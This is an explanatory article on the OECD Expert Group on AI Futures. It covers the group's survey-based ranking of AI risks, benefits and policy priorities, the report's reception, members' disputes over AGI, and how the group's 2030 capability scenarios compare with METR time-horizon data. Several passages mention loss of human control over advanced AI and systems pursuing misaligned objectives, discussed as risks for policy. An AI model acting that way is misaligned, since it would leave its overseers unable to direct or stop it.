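# Reception and influence of the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures' assessments

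## What did the OECD's expert group assess, and how did it choose its priorities?

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures is an informal panel of researchers, officials, company staff and campaigners that advises governments on the long-term benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, announced the group in July 2023. The OECD published the group's main result, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (the 2024 report), on 14 November 2024. It lists ten benefits of future AI, ten risks, and ten priorities for government policy. These thirty items are based on a survey in which members of the group scored a much longer list.

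### What weight an OECD paper carries

The OECD works mostly through research, comparison and persuasion. Its Council takes the decisions and oversees committees in which countries share experience and propose solutions, according to the Expert Group's founding concept note. Working parties on particular subjects sit under the committees, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, does the daily research and drafting. The Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO) covers AI. Member governments nominate its delegates, most of whom run AI policy in their own countries, according to *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a later paper in the same OECD series.

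The OECD's strongest text on AI is its formal recommendation of 2019, known as the OECD AI Principles, which it updated in May 2024. The recommendation is not legally binding, but governments endorse it, and Perset and colleagues report that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. The OECD classes the 2024 report as a policy paper, which has a much lower status. The report sets out evidence and options without committing any government to act on them.

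The Expert Group belongs to a network of AI experts that the OECD formed in 2020 to advise AIGO and the Secretariat "in an informal capacity". The OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which collects data and analysis on AI policy, runs the group jointly with the Strategic Foresight Unit in the Secretary-General's office. The group uses methods from strategic foresight, which means planning for several plausible futures without predicting one. In a submission to a United Nations advisory body, the OECD (2024) described the group's mandate as scanning for AI risks that cross borders, building scenarios and identifying solutions.

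### Who sits on the group

Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein chair the expert group. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Schönstein is a German official who came from the labour ministry and soon moved to the Federal Chancellery, where he heads general digital policy. In their announcement for the OECD, they wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ranged from a golden age to "an extinction-level risk", and that they had looked for members on different sides of the field's current debates.

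The group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. The OECD's published participant list for the first meeting, on 13 July 2023, includes staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and officials from Britain, Japan, Israel and the European Commission. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, and people from Access Now and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for work on the harms AI already causes. By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members.

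The expert group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the published summaries record positions without names. The summaries show that members agreed at the outset to respect diverging views and not to force a consensus. Members differed on how much attention to give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence across a broad range of tasks.

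### How the survey worked

The Secretariat first drafted a list of candidates from its own research and from earlier events and roundtables. Members commented on the draft and added to it, which produced a list of 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August 2023, members gave each item two scores between 0 and 10. The OECD defined both scores in its summary of the September meeting.

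*Importance* measured how much members thought governments should focus on an item. A 10 meant the most important issue for governments and the international community, a 6 meant an important issue outside the top rank, and a 0 meant no importance. Members had to weigh the size of an effect together with its probability, so someone who thought a catastrophe would be immense but very unlikely and someone who thought it would be modest but likely could both give it a 5.

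*Actionability* was a judgement of how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make over the next 10 to 20 years. Zero meant that governments could do nothing useful even together. Five meant partial or uncertain success, or success at unusual cost. Ten meant that governments were nearly certain to remove almost all of the risk, or to secure the benefit, by their own action. Members were asked to assume that the political will existed, so a high score means that governments could act effectively if they chose to and does not predict that they will.

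The Secretariat then plotted each item on a graph by its scores for importance and actionability, which gave four quadrants. Items that scored high on both became "policy opportunities" (called "low-hanging fruit" in the first draft). Important items that were harder for governments to act on were labelled "heightened attention needed", easy but less important items were "nice to haves", and items that scored low on both were "not high priority". At members' request, the Secretariat agreed to make clear that low actionability meant an item was hard to act on, not that it was a low priority.

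It also calculated the variance of each item's scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. If half the members give an item 10 and the other half give it 0, the average is 5, the same as if everyone had given it 5, but the variance is 25 instead of zero. The Secretariat treated high variance as a sign of where debate might be productive, and warned that an item's quadrant could conceal a lot of variance.

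Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit also used the scores to sketch desirable and undesirable futures, drawing on items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. In the desirable futures, governments control the training and release of high-risk models, good technical tools exist for making AI safe, and the benefits are widely shared. In the undesirable ones, international competition lowers safety standards and a select few receive the gains. The Secretariat planned to turn these sketches into scenarios for a meeting in November 2023, where members would consider which policies led towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

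### From 125 items to thirty

By the group's fifth meeting, on 25 June 2024, the list had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. According to the OECD's record, Rossi told members that the draft report listed the ten most important of each and added a gap analysis showing where governments had and had not begun to act.

The group chose ten of each kind, which meant keeping nearly half of the benefits, about a quarter of the risks, and fewer than one in six of the policy options. This also gave benefits and risks equal space. Members had rated risks somewhat higher in the early results, so a single ranking of everything would probably have looked more negative.

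The ten benefits are faster scientific progress, economic growth, less poverty and inequality, help with climate change and other urgent problems, better decisions and forecasts, better information, better health care and education, better jobs, stronger citizens and civil society, and more transparent institutions. The table below lists the risks and policy priorities in the order Perset and colleagues reprint them. The rows do not match risks with their remedies.

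| Priority risks | Policy priorities |
|---|---|
| More sophisticated malicious cyber activity | Clearer rules on AI harms, including liability |
| Manipulation, disinformation and fraud that damage democracy and social cohesion | Restricting or preventing certain "red line" uses |
| Races to develop and deploy AI with too little invested in safety | Disclosure of key information about some types of system |
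| Unexpected harms from poor methods of aligning AI objectives with human values | Risk management throughout the life of high-risk systems |
| Power concentrated in a few companies or countries | Curbing competitive races |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in research on safety and trustworthiness |
| Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | Education and retraining for a changing labour market |
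| Governments unable to keep pace with AI | Empowering stakeholders and society |
| Opaque systems that erode accountability | Curbing excessive concentration of power |
| Deeper inequality or poverty | Targeted action to secure particular benefits |

A system has *misaligned objectives* when the goal it pursues differs from what people actually want. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a blog post that explains the 2024 report in plain language, gives the example of a job application screening tool that learns from past hiring and repeats its discrimination. It adds that the consequences could be catastrophic as systems become more autonomous. *Race dynamics* arise when companies or countries put speed ahead of testing because they fear falling behind. *Concentration of power* is a concern because a few firms in a few countries control the computing infrastructure behind the most advanced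 models. Some experts think such firms could use control of the market to gain political power.

A *red line* is a use or behaviour of AI that governments prohibit outright, such as one that severely violates human rights. *Liability* rules determine who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. *Investment in safety research* would fund work on alignment, evaluations of what a model can do, and interpretability, the study of how a model produces its output.

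The 2024 report words its priorities cautiously. Governments should "consider approaches to restrict or prevent" certain uses that cross red lines, and "require or promote" disclosure. The OECD blog post is firmer, stating that governments should explicitly ban red-line uses and that developers should have to disclose how they built and tested their models. But the post carries a disclaimer that its opinions are those of its authors and not necessarily of the OECD or its member countries, so any comparison between a later law and the 2024 report should use the report's softer wording.

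### Loss of control

Loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop a highly capable AI system, has no entry of its own among the ten risks in the 2024 list. The co-chairs had considered it from the start. Their July 2023 announcement for the OECD gave "inability to control superhuman intelligence" as an example of the risks under study. The nearest entry in the 2024 list is the one on alignment, which describes the consequences only as "unexpected harms".

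Disagreement in the group is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for this. The concept note had described a broad consensus among experts that governments should plan for AGI, but members disagreed about the subject at the June 2024 meeting, held while the draft was out for comment. Several wanted a separate stream of work on AGI, including the risk that humans would struggle to keep control of it. Others thought AGI already got too much attention, or suspected large technology companies of promoting it to raise money. Members also disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent concept. Rossi proposed the dispute over loss of control as a possible topic for the group's second year, to help policymakers understand the different sides. This suggests the members had not settled the question when the Secretariat drafted the report.

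At that meeting, Rossi also proposed using formal OECD publications where thinking was aligned and member countries fully supported the content, and blog posts and working papers for exploratory material. Under that approach, a formal report would probably lean towards positions that most participants could accept.

### Whose report it is

The OECD Secretariat drafted the 2024 report and sent it to the expert group's members for comments, which it planned to incorporate before AIGO reviewed the text, according to the OECD summary of the June meeting. The abstract describes the report as "informed by insights from the Expert Group". It is not a joint statement by the members, so readers cannot assume that Russell, Bengio or any other member endorses a given sentence. The OECD's 38 member countries have not agreed to follow the ten priorities as policy either. But government delegates had a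 chance to object to the report before it came out, which sets it apart from a think tank's paper.

### The neighbouring bodies

The group met again on the day of publication, directly after a plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international partnership of governments and experts that combined with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. According to the OECD's (2025) summary, Bengio presented at the meeting a draft of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI that he chairs and that governments commissioned through the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. More than 100 independent experts, including advisers nominated by the OECD, other international organisations and over 30 countries, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

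The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first in a series of international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Later summits were held in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute.

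## How was the 2024 report received, and what was criticised?

The 2024 report attracted little public comment outside the OECD. A few news and research services announced it, a trade publication praised it at length, and one member of the Expert Group described the meeting held on publication day. Searches for the report's title turn up no extended critique. The group's own members raised the detailed objections, most of them before the report came out.

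### The outside response

The announcements mostly repeat the OECD's description of the report. The Living Library, an online digest of research on governance, reprinted most of the OECD abstract. DataGuidance's *International*, a notice on a subscription news service for privacy and compliance lawyers, gave the publication date and began with the benefits that the OECD wanted policymakers to focus on. An email bulletin of new economics papers on regulation also listed the report. These notices brought the report to people who follow regulation professionally, but they don't show that anyone agreed with it.

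PPC Land, a trade news site for digital marketers, was far more enthusiastic. It called the publication a "watershed moment" and the report "the most comprehensive international assessment of AI's future implications to date". The article gives little support for the second claim, since it doesn't compare the report with any other assessment. It also makes the report sound firmer than it is by saying that it recommends mandatory disclosure, when the actual wording is "require or promote". The article credits the text to the Expert Group's seventy specialists, although the Secretariat drafted it.

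Academic use is hard to measure. EconPapers, an index of economics research, listed no citations of the OECD report on 16 April 2026, seventeen months after publication. That count is too low, because Perset and colleagues reprinted the report's priorities in 2025. The index also covers little law, political science or computer science, where authors are more likely to cite a report on AI governance.

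The participant's account comes from Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research and media company Emerj and attended the group's first meeting in 2023. DeMello's article for Emerj, *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, reports what Faggella learned at the meeting of 14 November 2024. Some participants worried about losing human control of advanced AI, but most hesitated to make the risks of AGI a near-term priority. DeMello described the exchange as a rare candid discussion of AGI at the OECD.

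That account is useful because the OECD's summary of the same meeting does not mention AGI, but it is not a review of the 2024 report, which it does not discuss. "Most" is also only one participant's impression of the views at the meeting, and there is no record of a vote.

Safety researchers, campaign groups, companies or parliamentary committees may have commented on the report inside longer documents that a search by title would miss. If they did not, they may have found little to object to in a list of non-binding priorities, or they may never have read it.

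### When members raised their objections

The OECD's meeting summaries are the main record of criticism. They do not name who raised each objection, so readers cannot tell whether it came from a company, a ministry or a campaign group. The OECD published the summaries and was also responsible for the report.

Members discussed the group's aims in July 2023, the early survey results in September 2023, and plans for the second year in June 2024, while the draft report was out for comment. These meetings took place before the report was published, and members' comments were about the approach. On publication day, they discussed how to handle disagreement in future work. None of the summaries of these discussions contains a member's criticism of the finished text.

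### Consensus or disagreement

In September 2023, several members welcomed the areas of agreement the survey had found and advised keeping them at a high level. According to the OECD's summary, members agreed on controlling dangerous models and limiting concentrations of power. They also seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would do harm, while more controlled release might help. They were more likely to disagree about AI's specific effects.

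People who agree that governments should cooperate on AI can still disagree about what kind of cooperation would work. Many people propose AI treaties modelled on those for nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, one expert objected that the comparison fails because the harms of AI are invisible, and others replied that radiation is also invisible.

At the OECD group's first meeting, one member argued that narrowing the gap between experts' views on existential risk would make effective policy action possible. When advisers give a government opposite opinions, it has an easy excuse to wait.

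Other members saw the group's diversity as its strength and wanted to explore the disagreements. They suggested repeating the survey later to see whether anyone had changed their mind, and discussing why scores on some items varied so much. They also proposed the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a disputed subject until they agree on a fair description of their disagreement. The Secretariat had already measured the variance of each item's scores. It said it would consider a second survey and would share drafts so that members could check whether they described the debates fairly.

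Internal disagreements came up again on publication day, when participants wanted a clear procedure for handling them and publications that could reflect them. One expert suggested presenting the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus, according to the OECD's summary.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose four members score the importance of three risks from 0 to 10:

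| Scores | Mean | Variance | What the members think |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | Everyone considers the risk important |
| 10, 10, 4, 4 | 7 | 9 | Half consider it the most important issue there is, and half only somewhat important |
| 10, 8, 8, 2 | 7 | 9 | Three consider it a top issue and one almost dismisses it |

Ranking by mean treats all three risks alike. Variance separates the first from the other two, which answers part of the objection. But an even split and a lone dissenter can produce the same variance, and a government might reasonably respond differently to each. Publishing the full distribution would show the difference.

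The OECD's blog summary of the report lists ten risks without scores or any measure of spread, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which risks the members disagreed on.

### Breadth

The report's thirty priorities run from cyberattacks to job quality, and members disagreed about whether the group should cover so much. In September 2023 one expert argued that the governance of AI's broad effects on society should come before the narrower subject of AI safety. In this expert's view, a broad debate would take in every option available to institutions and suit governments with different needs, particularly in the Global South. Another expert agreed that governance was the final goal but saw work on safety as a fundamental step towards it, because it would help governments build the capacity to regulate.

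The final list includes both kinds of priority, with safety research alongside retraining and limits on concentrated power. Including both avoids choosing between them, but gives less guidance to a government that cannot act on every priority. Covering many subjects also does not ensure that many countries are represented. Some members had warned in July 2023 that the OECD could end up making standards for developing countries without their participation.

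Some members also questioned the scores, according to the OECD, because they thought people favour what they already know. AI safety is comparatively easy to grasp, which they suggested might explain some of the stronger responses in that area and the higher scores for risks than for benefits. If they were right, this is a serious weakness in a study of the future, since an unfamiliar danger would score low partly because it was unfamiliar.

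The Secretariat replied that later work would narrow its focus and use hypothetical scenarios to give members something concrete to think about. The final list gave equal space to risks and benefits, but this did not address bias in which risks were chosen.

Some members also found the survey too long for a wider audience. Others pointed out that it asked much more about AI's impact than about its speed, which matters because gradual change gives people and institutions more time to adapt. The Secretariat promised forecasting work on time horizons. By June 2024 the Strategic Foresight Unit was preparing an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to compare members' probability estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who are not necessarily AI experts.

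When a member asked in June 2024 for more attention to national security, the Secretariat replied that defence lies outside the OECD's remit, which restricted what it could recommend. This may be why none of the ten priority risks mentions weapons, though the Secretariat did not say so.

At the same meeting, Rossi presented the co-chairs' plan to do "narrow, deep, and unique" work in the second year. The group would concentrate on subjects where it and the OECD had an advantage over other organisations. The plan addressed the concern about breadth for future projects, but the 2024 report kept its original scope.

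### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

AGI was the most persistent subject at the June 2024 meeting. Members who wanted a dedicated workstream asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and industry leaders predicted, and how governments could prepare. Some added that AGI should be covered because policymakers were already hearing about it from the press and from companies whose mission was to develop it.

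One of the more cautious members accepted that AGI was worth discussing but did not want it to dominate the discussion. This member thought that people may have overestimated generative AI when it first appeared, and that narrower systems could pose tremendous challenges without reaching AGI. Another wanted the group to start with the evidence and prioritise the risks with the strongest empirical support and the largest impact.

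Much of this depends on how to treat missing evidence. Nobody can collect data on the effects of a system that does not yet exist, so a rule that favours well-documented risks will tend to rank AGI low, however dangerous it might be. Waiting for better evidence could leave governments too little time to prepare. But governments have limited attention, and preparing for a system that may never arrive would divert some of it from harms they can already see.

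One member suggested that the group could study large changes without assuming AGI by examining "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and the rest stay much the same. For instance, language models might become far more capable but still make things up. Analysts could then trace the effects of one change at a time.

The argument about scope continued after the report was published. In March 2025, when the co-chairs proposed scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI capabilities to transformative advances, some members found them too limited because they left out politics and economics, while others wanted firm bounds to keep them rigorous, according to the OECD (2025) summary.

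### A different way to rank risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, which deals with some of these objections. Experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 and covered 24 categories of AI risk. It was not designed to test the OECD's list.

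The Delphi experts divided probability across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The OECD's members had instead given one score that combined size and probability.

The extra detail can distinguish risks that a list based on means would have tied. Dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for races if organisations and governments continued their existing practices.

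These figures are still averages across the panel. An average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a fifth of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can check how the experts' answers were spread.

The study reports agreement more directly in its ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk. It defines consensus as 90% of experts scoring within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The agreement at the top of the scale is more impressive because the rule is stricter there, with only scores of 4 and 5 qualifying.

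The experts agreed much less about what worried them most. When each chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists. If they had chosen at random, each category would have appeared on 12.5% of lists.

The study is also relevant to the OECD members' worry about familiarity. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may seem more salient to them, though the severity scale may also have missed something the experts cared about.

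Cyberattacks, competitive races and concentrated power are prominent in both exercises. This overlap only modestly supports the OECD's choices, since both exercises drew on the same field. At least one person, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, attended the Expert Group's early meetings and also co-wrote the Delphi study.

The Delphi study is less useful to a government deciding what to do, because it covers no benefits and does not compare individual policies. The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive races fell to 7%. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts vague, so the experts may have had quite different measures in mind. The OECD survey, by contrast, had asked its members to score specific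 solutions.

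## How is the group's work connected with the International AI Safety Report, the summits and the safety institutes?

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest counterpart to the OECD's 2024 report, and the two projects share several experts. The Expert Group discussed a draft of the Safety Report in November 2024. In February 2026, the Safety Report included four scenarios for AI in 2030 that OECD staff had drafted and the group had reviewed.

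### Two assessments compared

The UK government commissioned the Safety Report from Bengio as a result of the Bletchley summit. The Expert Group had started work months earlier, so it has a separate origin.

Governments have less say over the International AI Safety Report than over the OECD's 2024 report, which government delegates reviewed before it was published. An independent team of more than 30 people writes the Safety Report and has full discretion over its content. Advisers nominated by governments and international organisations give only technical feedback.

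The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on AI risks and on ways of managing them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. The OECD group's 2024 report lists ten policy priorities, so a minister deciding what to do will learn more from it, though the Safety Report is the better source on how strong the evidence for a danger is.

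The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 one, which covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, to complement broader assessments such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel.

The narrower scope makes the two reports less alike. The 2026 Safety Report has separate sections on loss of control and on biological and chemical risks, neither of which has its own entry among the OECD's ten risks. The OECD list includes competitive races, concentrated power, surveillance and inequality, which have no risk section of their own in the Safety Report. Both cover cyberattacks and manipulation.

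### From Bletchley to a set of scenarios

The Expert Group held its third meeting on 9 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, according to the OECD's *AI Futures* page. When the group met in September, the Secretariat had already chosen November for a scenario exercise, so the timing is weak evidence that the summit prompted the meeting.

Britain's Government Office for Science had produced its own scenarios for the summit in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, for which it consulted more than 70 experts. Most of them thought that governments would have to intervene to reduce the risks and secure the benefits. The report deliberately left out any largely benign future, whereas the OECD group had sketched desirable futures as well as undesirable ones.

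A direct link with the Safety Report came a year later, on 14 November 2024, when Bengio presented the draft to the Expert Group with Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, the Montreal AI research institute that Bengio founded. An interim version had gone to the Seoul summit, and the final version was due at the Paris summit. According to the OECD summary, participants welcomed the draft. They discussed when developers should release AI models openly and thought it depended on the case. They also wanted better ways to bring scientific findings into policymaking, and a clear separation between reports on the science and reports on policy responses.

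Later in the meeting Yuko Harayama, who heads GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three possible projects for 2025, on AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and designing AI to be safe from the start. Members appreciated the proposals, but the discussion settled on two kinds of scenario. One would explore how AI capabilities might develop, and the other how those capabilities could affect sectors such as health care and education.

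The OECD summary explains the choice of project by saying that the group should use its comparative advantage, which included foresight methods. One expert added that nobody could predict AI's effects without first understanding the technology. Bengio's presentation may also have influenced the choice, although the summary does not connect the two. The presentation attributed experts' disagreements about risk mainly to their different expectations of how fast AI would advance, a question that capability scenarios address.

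### The 2030 trajectories paper

The group discussed its scenario work again at its seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025 (OECD, 2025). Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, in February 2026. They describe four scenarios and consider all of them plausible.

OECD staff wrote this paper and interviewed nine technical experts for it, including Russell and Bengio. The Expert Group reviewed the proposed scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues refined them in response to its feedback. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, also contributed. The paper carries a notice that its opinions are those of its authors, so, like the 2024 report, it is not a joint statement by the Expert Group.

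| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do a range of tasks that take people hours, but need detailed prompting and checking | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting much faster after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, while people review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
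| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, while people set the general direction | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine capabilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. A score of 5 is roughly human level. The OECD had rated the best systems of late 2024 at 2 or 3 on every capability. If progress stalls, the scores stay there. If it accelerates, seven of the nine reach 5, while physical manipulation and robotic intelligence reach 4.

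Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance much more than others. "Forgetful AI", for example, reasons and creates well but cannot retain anything new it learns. These variants resemble the "mediocre futures" that a member of the Expert Group suggested in June 2024, though Hobbs and colleagues cite no source for the idea.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which had divided the group, appears as a variant of the fastest scenario. Hobbs and colleagues define AGI as a system at least as capable as humans on all nine indicators. This gives people who disagree about whether AGI is likely a shared definition to use, though it does not settle their disagreement.

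### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues decline to say how likely each scenario is because they think the evidence is too uncertain. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. Some thought AI might surpass humans by 2030, while others doubted it would do so even within several decades.

Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision and may discourage governments from preparing only for the most likely future. But "plausible" can describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a government deciding how much to spend on preparation needs to know roughly which. The paper gives some indication, since the experts, when asked what they expected by 2030, described performance in line with the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues.

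Bengio and colleagues print the scenarios in the same chapter as some forecasts that, unlike the scenarios, include probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. These estimates don't directly apply to the OECD's fastest scenario, which describes a level of ability in 2030 rather than the amount of progress in a two-year period.

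### What the Safety Report used

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio wrote that the Safety Report drew on new OECD research to present more specific scenarios. The chapter on AI capabilities by 2030 identifies that research as the trajectories paper. It shortens the paper's four scenarios but keeps each one's description of AI in 2030, explanation of how it might come about and historical comparison. It leaves out the variants and capability scores.

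In its online notice for the paper, the OECD likewise counts it as a contribution to the Safety Report. Members of the Safety Report's team also helped with the paper, and Hobbs and colleagues thank them for discussions and input.

The overlap in people is larger than those acknowledgements show. OECD staff interviewed nine experts. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, and six others are senior advisers to it: Russell, Fredrik Heintz, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn and Alvaro Soto. An eighth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK AI Security Institute, which provides much of the Safety Report's secretariat. The Safety Report's published lists of contributors show no such connection for the ninth, Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University.

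This readily explains how the scenarios moved from one project to the other, but it also means that their appearance in the Safety Report does not independently confirm them. Bengio and colleagues say that experts informed the scenarios, but most of the experts interviewed were the Safety Report's own advisers.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote in the foreword to the Safety Report that organisers would showcase it at the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Governments at the summit could therefore read the report's summary of the OECD scenarios, whether or not they used it.

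### Testing the scenarios against newer data

Hobbs and colleagues used information available up to October 2025. For software, they relied on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The paper starts from a horizon of 137 minutes, which OpenAI's GPT-5 reached in 2025, and a doubling time of seven months.

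Each scenario extends that trend to mid-2030 differently. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it continues, the doubling time stays at seven months. If it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary.

Eight doublings at seven months each take 56 months and multiply 137 minutes by 256, which gives about 35,000 minutes. The paper lists this as 24 days, so it must be counting 24-hour days. It also uses a calendar month of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, whereas a full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. A task at the paper's one-month limit would therefore take that employee more than four months.

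*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's largely software tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how long models would take to get from 27 hours to each level at that pace and at the OECD paper's pace of one doubling every seven months.

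| Level | Task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 level if progress stalls | 4 hours | Already passed | Already passed |
| Mid-2030 level if progress slows | 48 hours | 3 months | 6 months |
| One month of full-time work | 167 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| Mid-2030 level if progress continues | 576 hours | 16 months | 31 months |
| The paper's limit of one calendar month | 730 hours | 17 months | 33 months |

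On software tasks, AI has already passed the level that Hobbs and colleagues gave for 2030 if progress stalled. Even at the slower pace, models would reach the "progress continues" level in mid-2029, a year early. A plateau is still possible, but it would now start from a much higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this, noting that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

Progress has also been faster than in the paper's accelerating scenario. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, the time horizon would have been about 10 hours with a steady seven-month doubling time and about 11 hours in the accelerating scenario, but METR measured 27 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR has added longer and harder tasks since 2025.

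Software horizons are weak evidence of which of the two faster scenarios is coming true. The "progress continues" level is 576 hours, and the paper records anything above 730 hours only as more than a month. These two figures are less than half a doubling apart. Evidence about learning, social skills and robots would distinguish the scenarios better.

### How far the software results apply

METR's figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, changed how the calculation treats the times that people took on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so 27 hours might be 12 or 62. Twelve hours would still be well above the stalled level, while 62 would already exceed the 48 hours expected in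 2030 if progress slowed. At METR's pace, an error of that size would shift the dates in the table by about four months.

A success rate of 50% is also too low for most work. GPT-5's horizon fell from 137 minutes to 26 when the tests required success 80% of the time. In the "progress continues" scenario, AI systems complete month-long tasks with high reliability, so the table's dates are probably too early for that part of the scenario.

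A computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks, unlike those to many professional tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article on tests that called for more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

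Data from real workplaces support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is roughly five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. The delay would be longer if the gap kept growing, as Naam argues it has.

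The scenarios also cover abilities that software tests do not measure. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can manage lasting social relationships and guide robots through some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses. Hobbs and colleagues found much slower progress in one physical task, autonomous driving, where the length of drive a system could complete was doubling about every 20 months. METR's results are strong evidence against a stall in software, but they do not show which scenario best describes professional work as a whole.

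### The safety institutes

According to the OECD summary of the June 2024 meeting, members of the Expert Group warned against duplicating the work of other organisations and thought this might become harder to avoid as more countries set up AI safety institutes. They also agreed that the group should focus on the future and leave present and very near-term questions to others. This suggests a workable division of labour in which the institutes can test existing models while the group considers future ones.

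Staff at the UK institute have helped to shape an OECD paper. Sandbrink, who leads the institute's work on strategic awareness, was one of the nine experts interviewed for the trajectories paper. The institute also supplies nine of the 14 people in the Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila supplies the other five, including Prud'homme. Two of the institute's nine, Patrick King and Hannah Merchant, are among the Safety Report staff whom Hobbs and colleagues thank for their input. These contacts are not evidence that the institute changed how it tests AI because of anything the Expert Group wrote.

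## Has the group's work changed OECD, G7 or national policy?

None of the cases below proves that the Expert Group influenced policy, though some come closer than others. Proof would require showing that the OECD or a government would have made a different decision without the group. A policy can resemble the group's advice for other reasons, because governments and companies were already discussing disclosure, risk thresholds and AI agents when the 2024 report came out, and many of the same specialists advise several organisations at once.

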